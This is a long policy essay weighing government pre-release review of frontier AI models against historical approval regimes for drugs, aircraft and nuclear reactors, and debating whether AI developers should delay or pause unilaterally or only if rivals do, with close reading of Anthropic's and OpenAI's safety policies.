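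The burden of proof on developers could instead grow with a model's ability. If testers can show that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its developer would need to show little else. Once testers can no longer show that, the developer would have to prove that its safeguards work. This fits METR's reasoning, and developers would have to prove the most when a mistake would do the most harm. However, it requires tests of ability that still work on the strongest models.

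A staged release can supply some of the evidence that a laboratory cannot, as the weeks of public use did for METR. But a release without incident is weak evidence about rare disasters. If 10,000 people use a model and none causes a catastrophe, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such users would. At that rate, 100 million users could include up to 30,000 who would cause one. The early users also tend to be vetted professionals, the people least likely to attempt an attack. Open weights cannot be released in stages, so the developer or the regulator has to decide on the laboratory evidence alone.

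## What approval before sale has cost and prevented in other industries

American drug companies have needed a regulator's clearance to sell a new drug since 1938, and the makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors work under similar rules. Supporters of a power to block AI releases point to the disasters these rules prevented, while opponents point to products that reached the market late or not at all.

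### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women abroad took for morning sickness. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that Canada and 20 other countries had already approved it. American law then required evidence only of safety, and a drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected, normally within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the company's tests were inadequate. She kept asking for more data, and each incomplete answer restarted the review period.

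Kelsey was still asking in November 1961, when German doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed at least 10,000 children worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. At the West German rate, the United States, with just over three times the population, would have had about 16,000 cases. That estimate is probably too high, since West Germans took a lot of medicines. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the actual American number at 17.

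Thalidomide reached Americans partly through a gap in the law that let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing with almost no supervision. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and about 20,000 patients took them. Ten women who got the drug this way had deformed babies. A law that covered only an AI model's public release would leave a similar gap for models that a developer gives to its staff or to chosen partners.

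The Cato Institute (2024) disputes the usual moral of the thalidomide story, because Kelsey had not rejected the drug and the FDA might eventually have approved it. Two drug researchers quoted by the institute think that even the stricter law of 1962 would have let it through. Rats and mice are much less sensitive to thalidomide than people are, so tests on them might have missed the danger. If the researchers are right, the delay itself protected Americans, by allowing time for evidence of harm to arrive from countries that had approved the drug earlier. American officials holding back a new frontier model could not count on such evidence, since usually nobody abroad would be using it yet.

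In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the agency's review deadline.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) by counting drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To see whether the law explained the fall, he fitted a model to the years before it, using prescriptions sold and spending on doctors. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He valued the missing drugs by what buyers had paid for earlier ones, and estimated the net loss to patients at roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

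Peltzman also looked for the law's intended benefit. If companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience, but they had held steady.

The FDA told a Senate hearing in 1973 that the flow of important new drugs had been stable for 22 years, which would mean the drugs lost to the law were mostly minor. Peltzman later replied that the agency's classification was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a significant change. Senators objected that doctors often prescribe badly, so sales are a poor measure of a drug's worth. Peltzman's model also rested on only 15 years of data.

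The pharmacologist William Wardell compared particular drugs available in Britain and the United States, as Peltzman's critics had demanded. He concluded that American patients had lost more than they gained from the stricter approach. By 1974 the FDA had retracted its earlier denials. Seidman found that one sceptical official could block heart drugs almost alone, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972.

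Peltzman measured the cost of replacing a fairly quick safety review with an open-ended review of safety and effectiveness, and his paper left out any gain in safety. His figure is often used as the cost of letting a regulator block products, but the FDA could already do that before 1962. Most AI proposals would not ask a developer to prove that its model is useful, so the pre-1962 drug law is the closer comparison.

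### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the new system. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimate that quicker access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and led to the loss of at most 56,000. For that upper limit, they assumed that the new system was responsible for every drug later withdrawn as unsafe and that none of those drugs had helped anyone.

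The deadlines also had a drawback. Approvals bunched up just before them, and *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that the drugs approved then had 6.92 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, and 3.27 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times. The FDA had rejected an earlier version of this finding. CTV News reported that its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency would not approve a drug that was not ready. Carpenter and his colleagues rechecked their statistics and stood by them. The deadlines could still have saved more life overall while making some individual decisions worse.

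How strict a review should be also depends on the disease. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that the best figure would be 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, but 1.2% for prostate cancer. An AI regulator could likewise set a stricter standard for the risk of epidemics than for the risk of fraud.

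Regulators tend to err towards delay because the victims of a bad approval can be found and photographed, while people who die waiting for an approval usually never know that an earlier one would have saved them. An FDA commissioner complained in the 1970s that Congress had never held a hearing on the agency's failure to approve a drug.

### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

The FAA checks an aircraft in two main steps. It certifies the design of a new type and all its parts, and then certifies that the manufacturer can build aircraft that match that design. The agency cannot employ enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the work on its behalf.

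Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 under this system. It had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, from the FAA and from pilots. Some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of problems and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing had made the software more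 powerful late in development, and key documents at the agency still described the weaker version.

The MAX was also legally a revision of a plane first certified in the 1960s, so the review concentrated on what had changed, and Boeing played down how much MCAS mattered. An AI developer could likewise present a new model as a minor update. The FAA was slow to use its power. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

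Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the employees who do the work. Certification otherwise has a good record. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, although nobody can separate certification's contribution from that of pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. The MAX inquiries apply most directly to Anthropic's draft bill, which would let a developer pay its own evaluator. An outside evaluator would be more independent than a Boeing engineer, but would still depend on the developer to reveal what had changed.

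### Why reactors became expensive

American nuclear power is the usual example of regulation stifling an industry. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its requirements while many reactors were under construction, so their owners had to redo finished work. This delayed construction and increased the interest owed on loans, and where utilities burned coal instead, the air pollution killed people.

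Licensing was only one cause, however. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which holds in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Safety rules can themselves require more supervision, so it is hard to separate the costs of regulation from those of poor management.

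The owners of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. They planned to finish by 2017, but the second reactor did not begin commercial operation until 2024, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Most of that overrun came after the licence was granted, and the main contractor went bankrupt during the project.

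Late changes to the rules should cost a software developer less than a builder, because the developer has no concrete to tear out. A regulator could still waste months of a developer's work by changing its tests after the developer had trained a model to meet them.

### What carries over to AI

Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell compared FDA approval with AI regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out certain experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly.

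A pill contains the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer can change an AI model overnight, so a regulator would struggle to define the product it had approved. Several companies may share responsibility for the finished system, and its harms, unlike those of most drugs, can spread beyond the user. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone understands the possible harms well enough to estimate their probabilities. They do not rule out requiring approval, though, because milder rules and better tests could supply some of the missing knowledge.

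*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) cites their paper but is more favourable, arguing that governments should seriously consider approval regulation once they have made several preparations. Mark and Scher would borrow the FDA's practice of contact between developer and regulator at every stage of development, which should leave fewer surprises after approval. They would also borrow built-in accident prevention from nuclear power, such as cutting a system off from outside networks. Both would help with dangers that appear before release.

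AI failures are harder to trace than plane crashes, because crash investigators can recover flight recorders, while a hacker has no reason to reveal which model helped. Doctors took about four years to trace even thalidomide's distinctive injuries to the drug. An AI regulator might therefore wait a long time to learn that it had made a mistake, and would struggle to improve its tests by learning from failures, as the FAA learns from crashes.

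Speed may be the biggest mismatch between approval in these industries and frontier AI. The FDA aims to review urgent drugs in six months and most others in ten. Belfield assumed in 2024 that companies could manage frontier training runs only once or twice a year, and a long review might be bearable at that pace. But in 2026, only about two months separated the broad launch of GPT-5.6 from the release of Astra. A regulator could keep up by skipping minor updates, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on the manufacturer to say which changes are minor. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually approve training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some risky biological experiments. That would mean fewer reviews, because there are fewer training runs than releases, but officials would have to judge a model before anyone knew what it could do.

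### Thirty days, ninety days or no deadline

The cost of a review depends on how much better the new model is than the one people already have. Suppose the new model is worth an extra $10 billion a year to its users. The table shows what each delay would cost them, and how much the review would have to reduce the chance of a disaster to justify that cost. The $10 trillion epidemic, from the earlier example, and the $100 billion cyberattack are both invented.

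| Length of review | Benefit lost | Cut needed in the chance of a $10 trillion epidemic | Cut needed in the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $0.8 billion | 1 in 12,000 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 90 days | $2.5 billion | 1 in 4,000 | 2.5 percentage points |
| One year | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 10 percentage points |

A month's review is easy to justify on these numbers if it has any real chance of preventing an epidemic. A year's review to prevent a cyberattack would be justified only if its tests were very good. The benefit of a review depends on how much it reduces the risk, so a long review that finds nothing useful delays the release for no benefit.

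A thirty-day review could cost even less than the table suggests if officials worked alongside the developer's own testers. Thirty days is enough time to look for jailbreaks and security flaws, but perhaps not to study thoroughly how a model behaves when it works alone. The UK's AI Security Institute ran out of time for that part of its work on Astra. A deadline this short would also tempt officials to rush, as the FDA's deadlines seem to have done.

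A 90-day review would have lasted longer than the gap between GPT-5.6's broad launch and Astra's release. Developers could still release as many models, each three months later, if they didn't need public feedback on one before building the next. The larger worry is that hospitals and utilities would wait three more months for help finding flaws in their software, while attackers kept whatever tools they already had. Early access for vetted defenders would avoid much of this delay, but Trump's June order gives the government 30 days before even trusted partners get the model.

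Without a deadline for approval, some models might never be released. In the earlier error-rate example, the strict test stopped about five safe models a year, and each could stay off sale indefinitely. Peltzman's figures suggest that companies develop fewer products when approval becomes slow and uncertain, and the FDA's handling of heart drugs shows how much can depend on one official. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, points out that patients turn to unregulated and possibly unsafe treatments while they wait for approved ones. AI users could similarly turn to models that nobody has tested.

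A firm deadline can also let a dangerous product through. If the law had capped Kelsey's review at 90 days, thalidomide could have gone on sale in December 1960, almost a year before the German warning. Khan's proposal for limited extensions to OpenAI's deadline has the same problem, because a cap that stops officials from stalling would also stop a reviewer with a justified suspicion. Such a reviewer could continue if the law allowed extensions beyond the cap with a judge's approval.

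There is very little evidence on the size of these costs for AI. There appears to be no public estimate of what users lost, or which attacks defenders failed to stop, because of the 18-day stop on Fable 5 or the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Economists took 11 years to estimate the cost of the 1962 drug law and 16 years to weigh the lives saved and lost under the 1992 drug law. Congress would probably have to choose the length of an AI review long before it had comparable figures.

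## The case for holding back even if rivals do not

American law does not yet make a developer wait for a government decision before releasing a model, so a developer that thinks its next model is dangerous has to decide for itself what to do. Some people argue that it should hold the model back, or stop work on more powerful ones, even if its competitors carry on.

Few people in the industry think holding back alone would be easy. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask their employers to slow down alone.

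Much of the debate is about pausing training rather than delaying the release of a finished model. In both cases, a developer must decide whether to hold back if its rivals do not, but the two differ in what the developer gives up and what outsiders can see.

### Irving's plan for a pause

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that one company could begin without anyone else's agreement:

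1. The company announces that it has stopped research on making its models more capable. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or small experiments with the same aim as well.
2. It defines the pause itself, in terms of its own teams and projects.
3. It moves the affected staff to products and to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.
4. It invites other companies and governments to join, and works with them to strengthen the definition.
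5. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it resumes training.

Letting the company write its own definition avoids a long negotiation. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would require much more agreement. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause related work, other developers would hear of the failure and pause too, and all of them would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as failing and which work is related. A company acting alone can name the teams that will stop, though it may be tempted to leave out the project that matters most.

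Moving staff to other work lets the company keep its people and continue selling its existing models. But the researchers might not accept the move. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the people who make models more capable often have the highest status and long-standing connections in a company. They could threaten to leave together for a competitor, and if they left, the pause would strengthen the rival it was meant to influence.

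Irving also disputes the common belief that a conditional promise to stop is easier to get from a company than an unconditional one. The argument for it is that a company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop if its rivals do, since it would then lose less. Irving replies that a conditional promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about other people's strategies, which companies rarely do.

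A developer can start a pause of its own by judging only its own models and plans. If it has instead promised to stop if its two closest rivals do, it must also judge what they are doing. Suppose one rival postpones a model for a month, saying it needs more testing, and the other announces nothing but releases only a small update that season. The developer's executives would have to decide whether this counts as stopping and, if so, halt work worth billions of dollars.

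Irving argues only that a conditional promise is not always easier to get than a unilateral pause, not that the pause is always easier. Under his plan, the company must still eventually decide whether anyone has followed, so the ambiguity is only postponed. But by then it will have seen how rivals responded to a real pause, which is better evidence than a guess about a hypothetical one. It will also have already stopped while the evidence is unclear, whereas a company with a conditional promise would carry on.

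The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that a call for a pause is really a call for a permanent stop, because nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of never restarting is low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology they consider so valuable. Irving's plan avoids Decker's problem if rivals refuse to join, since the pause then ends. If they do join, somebody still has to decide when it is safe to restart.

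A developer could apply the same steps to a finished model. It might announce a delay, move more people onto safeguards, ask rivals to hold back models of similar ability, and release its own after 60 days if none did. Outsiders could easily check that the model was not on sale, but it would be much harder to check whether the company was using it internally to build the next one. If it was, the company might lose customers during the delay but keep most of its technical lead.

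### "Stop unilaterally, raise awareness"

Irving wrote his plan in answer to *Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026). Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for a position more drastic than Irving's, which Alexander opposes. As he defines it, SURA demands that everyone who takes the danger of misaligned AI seriously act on it. Companies must stop regardless of what they expect their rivals to do, employees must resign, including those who work on safety, and countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries race on. Alexander adds that people who take this position have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

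Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defends SURA in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) but describes it more narrowly, as advice to individuals. In his version, someone who works at a frontier AI company and believes it is recklessly building a technology that could end the world should quit immediately and explain why to the media and governments.

A temporary delay by a company differs from either version. Under Irving's plan, nobody has to resign, and the company can resume. The effect on safety work may even be the opposite, because a company that pauses and moves its staff has more people working on alignment, while one that carries on after its alignment researchers resign has fewer. A person could therefore support Irving's pause and still think safety staff should keep their jobs.

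Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could weaken the careful companies if the race went on, but he expects more reasonable forms to help on balance. This is partly because he believes people who resign from major AI companies and raise the alarm change minds.

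### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Mowshowitz thinks that people who find they are helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously stop, and that they need a very good reason to carry on. A rival's decision to build the same thing does not automatically count as one, just as people do not usually excuse a company for dumping poison in a river because the factory upstream does it too.

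Drawing on the Golden Rule and Immanuel Kant, Buterin argues that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did so. A developer that thinks "we are the good guys, so we should get there first" fails this test, because every other developer can think the same, and if they all do, they all race. Buterin takes the idea partly from Alexander's own earlier essays, which praised honest debate for favoring people who are right. A race to build powerful AI does not favor the good side in this way.

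Philosophers have for decades examined the excuse that refusing to do something harmful would change nothing. Jonathan Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the research did not happen but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses.

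Glover took the excuse seriously because he thought that whether an act is wrong depends heavily on its consequences. He contrasted it with a principle from a lecture by the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may dominate the world, but not through me. Glover thought that people who follow this principle without exception risk caring more about their own moral purity than about the people their choice affects. But he also warned that people who use the excuse can overlook side effects. For example, a scientist who refuses a job may encourage others to refuse, and one who accepts may find it easier to take the next bad job.

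Derek Parfit gave a different answer to the same problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

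Parfit's answer means that several AI companies cannot all escape blame for a disaster by pointing at one another. It gives less guidance to a company that is sure the others will carry on, since the man still dies if only one of the two gunmen lowers his weapon.

Few frontier developers rely on this excuse alone. They usually claim that they would do the work better than whoever would replace them, with stronger safeguards or more alignment research. That claim leads to the best reply to the moral argument, which is that if a careful developer makes a disaster less likely by staying in the race, its withdrawal could leave everyone in more danger. Alexander compares withdrawal to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

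In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Ben Pace (2026) thinks these are the wrong comparisons. He imagines drug cartels in Mexico raising an army to overthrow the government. A group of citizens raises a second army to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second army or arrest it too. In another example, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one, and justifies this by saying its staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

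The two sets of analogies differ in whether good intentions make the dangerous thing safer. Ukraine's weapons help protect Ukrainians, but a doomsday device kills people whoever builds it. Which comparison fits an AI model depends on the risk. A developer with good safeguards can make its model harder for a terrorist to use. But if nobody knows how to keep a very powerful system under control, a well-meaning developer is in much the same position as a careless one. The moral argument for holding back is therefore strongest for work that could lead to loss of control, and weaker for a release whose main danger is misuse.

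### A pause as a costly signal

Companies have warned about the dangers of AI for years while building more of it. Officials can easily suspect that such warnings are advertising, or an attempt to get rules that hurt competitors. If a company gave up a large amount of money, its warnings would be harder to dismiss. The story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]* imagines Anthropic pausing at a cost of $200 billion, and a financial analyst admitting that the usual explanation, a publicity stunt, no longer makes sense.

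Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a company sincerely believes its models are dangerous, and otherwise assumes it wants publicity. How much an announcement should change the official's mind depends on how much more likely a sincere company is to make it than one seeking publicity. The percentages in this table are invented.

| What the company does | Chance that a sincere company would do it | Chance that a publicity-seeking company would do it | Official's belief that the company is sincere |
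|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Pauses for two weeks | 50% | 20% | 52% |
| Pauses at enormous cost | 20% | 1% | 90% |

The warning barely changes the official's mind, because a company that wanted only publicity would give it too. Such a company would almost never accept the expense of the pause, so the pause is persuasive.

This is a problem for Irving's plan. Keeping the staff, selling existing products and promising to resume if nobody follows all make a pause cheaper, and so easier for a board to accept, but they also make it less convincing. A company that wants a pause to be both acceptable to its board and convincing would have to find one that it could survive but would never choose just for publicity.

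Governments could send such signals too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) proposes a plan that resembles Irving's, but for countries. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiations on an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

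Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also estimates how much time some smaller steps would gain. Delaying a pretraining run, the long first stage of a model's training, by six weeks while other research continued would put off dangerous capabilities by only about two or three days. The time gained would do little to justify such a delay, so the case for it would have to rest on persuading someone.

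To persuade outsiders, a company must also convince them that its pause is real. David Manheim has objected that a company's announcement of a unilateral halt is not credible without assurances, and that a halt would favour the least responsible developers. Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, replied that "not credible" sounded too strong. Manheim's point about credibility applies more to training, which happens out of sight, than to a release. A company could address that concern by letting an outside body inspect its computers and publish the findings.

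Even a credible pause shows only that the company is sincere, and officials may still conclude that it is mistaken. Less cautious rivals may also keep advancing. Anthropic warned of this danger in June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The company that paused would then have given up money and influence it could have used to argue for binding rules.

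A costly warning can also backfire. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) supports trying hard to build the ability to restrain AI development, but worries that badly executed efforts could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself. Decker adds that if campaigners treat working at an AI laboratory as indecent, companies will take any warning from them as a ploy. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.

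### Promises under pressure

One argument for holding back is that it keeps a company's safety promises credible. A promise to delay a dangerous release matters most when a rival has just launched something better and investors are impatient, since the company would probably delay anyway if doing so were easy. If it drops the promise under that pressure, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, outsiders learn that the promise held only while it was easy to keep.

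This matters because many companies' plans depend on stopping later. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". People outside Anthropic can't easily tell when its leaders have changed their minds. The leaders would also face the decision when stopping is hardest, with the most powerful models yet and the most money at stake.

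In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. CA23 argues that this lead may be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have only a few weeks to solve the problems that justified the race, while rivals caught up. Anthropic has never paused for a week, so outsiders have little reason to expect that it would use the time as planned.

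Small delays now could give a company practice at delaying and outsiders a record to judge it by. Lifland welcomes Amodei's commitment to try a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses a new model for AI research, partly because the company would learn how to carry one out. Lifland estimates that keeping the waiting period throughout the transition to much more powerful AI would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

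The best reply is that breaking a bad promise can be more responsible than keeping it. A company that promised to stop, expecting others to do the same, may find years later that stopping would let a developer with no safeguards take the lead. It could have avoided this problem by stating its conditions at the start. If it had said it would resume after 90 days unless another company joined, it could resume without breaking its promise.

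The trust argument therefore supports precise promises more than unconditional ones. A company that adopted Irving's plan would need to publish how long it would wait and what would count as a rival following. Without those terms, it could resume whenever the pressure grew and say it had kept its word. It could strengthen the promise by letting an outside body decide whether the terms had been met.

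## The case for delaying only if rivals do

A developer can also announce that it will delay only under certain conditions, including how its rivals behave. Anthropic has done this since February 2026. For more than two years before that, it promised to hold back dangerous models whatever its competitors did.

Defenders of the change argue that a developer that delays alone loses ground to less careful competitors without preventing the release of a dangerous model.

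### How Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Its central promise, as worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic therefore had to delay a model if the safeguards it needed were not ready.

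Anthropic loosened some details first. In October 2024 it extended the longest allowed gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because staff had been repeating tests to meet the shorter deadline instead of improving them. In May 2025 it decided that its stronger security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that a novice seeking a weapon was more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard.

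Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

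Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *Time* magazine much the same reason, saying it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change inside the company, thought the earlier fixed commitments had been a mistake and preferred ambitious but achievable goals. Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust, because people had relied on the old promises when deciding how much to believe Anthropic.

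Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Giving up the pledge at that point was more honest than giving it up in the middle of a race would have been. But Anthropic acted on a prediction, without having seen a pause of its own make the world less safe.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the rules on competitors. The policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The appendix makes two commitments to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

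A model crosses that threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research, and seemed likely to increase further. Doubling is a demanding test because yearly gains multiply. If computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times more effective in a year, two years' progress in one year means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

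So the commitments to delay do not cover a model merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. For biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain particular safeguards, but Appendix A contains no commitment to wait for its rivals or with them.

The table applies the appendix to five situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
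| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| Several competitors are close, and one of them has weak protections | No delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell how close or how careful its competitors are | To use its best judgment |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

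Anthropic is freed from the first promise if it has even one close competitor, and from the second if even one competitor is careless. Neither promise therefore applies in a race between several developers, some more cautious than others, which is the kind of race people usually worry about.

Uncertainty also favours carrying on. Suppose four competitors are near the threshold and all are careful, but Anthropic has only an 80% chance of getting strong evidence of this for each one. If those chances are independent, Anthropic will have the evidence it needs about all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

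*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American securities regulators on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

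Appendix A covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the November statement may satisfy half of the first condition. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be hard to find if CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead may be less than a month.

Since April, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed it to delay when the appendix does not require it to, and the company now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's written promises mostly depend on what its rivals do, and they did not clearly require this pause.

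### Who decides whether the condition is met?

Anthropic decides for itself whether a risk assessment is good enough and what it may then develop or deploy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make these decisions. The officer also settles questions about how to interpret the policy.

Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure when it relies heavily on marginal risk, arguing that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must then approve the risk report. If Anthropic also thinks the industry's overall danger is high, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation.

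Outsiders can comment on Anthropic's decisions but cannot overrule them. If Anthropic removes important information from the public version of a report covering a highly capable model, at least one external reviewer must examine the report and can publish disagreements. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, as long as Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

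Anthropic has revised the threshold several times. In February it was the point at which a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The July version excludes cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays steady because something else slows it. This exclusion can reasonably be defended, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But each revision also changes when Anthropic would have to delay, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

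### Rival clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than the rival.

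Under that clause, OpenAI has a requirement by default, which it can loosen if a rival is careless. Anthropic has no fixed duty to delay, but it can acquire one if its rivals are cautious or it has no rivals. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, because OpenAI's requirement would still apply and Anthropic's would not.

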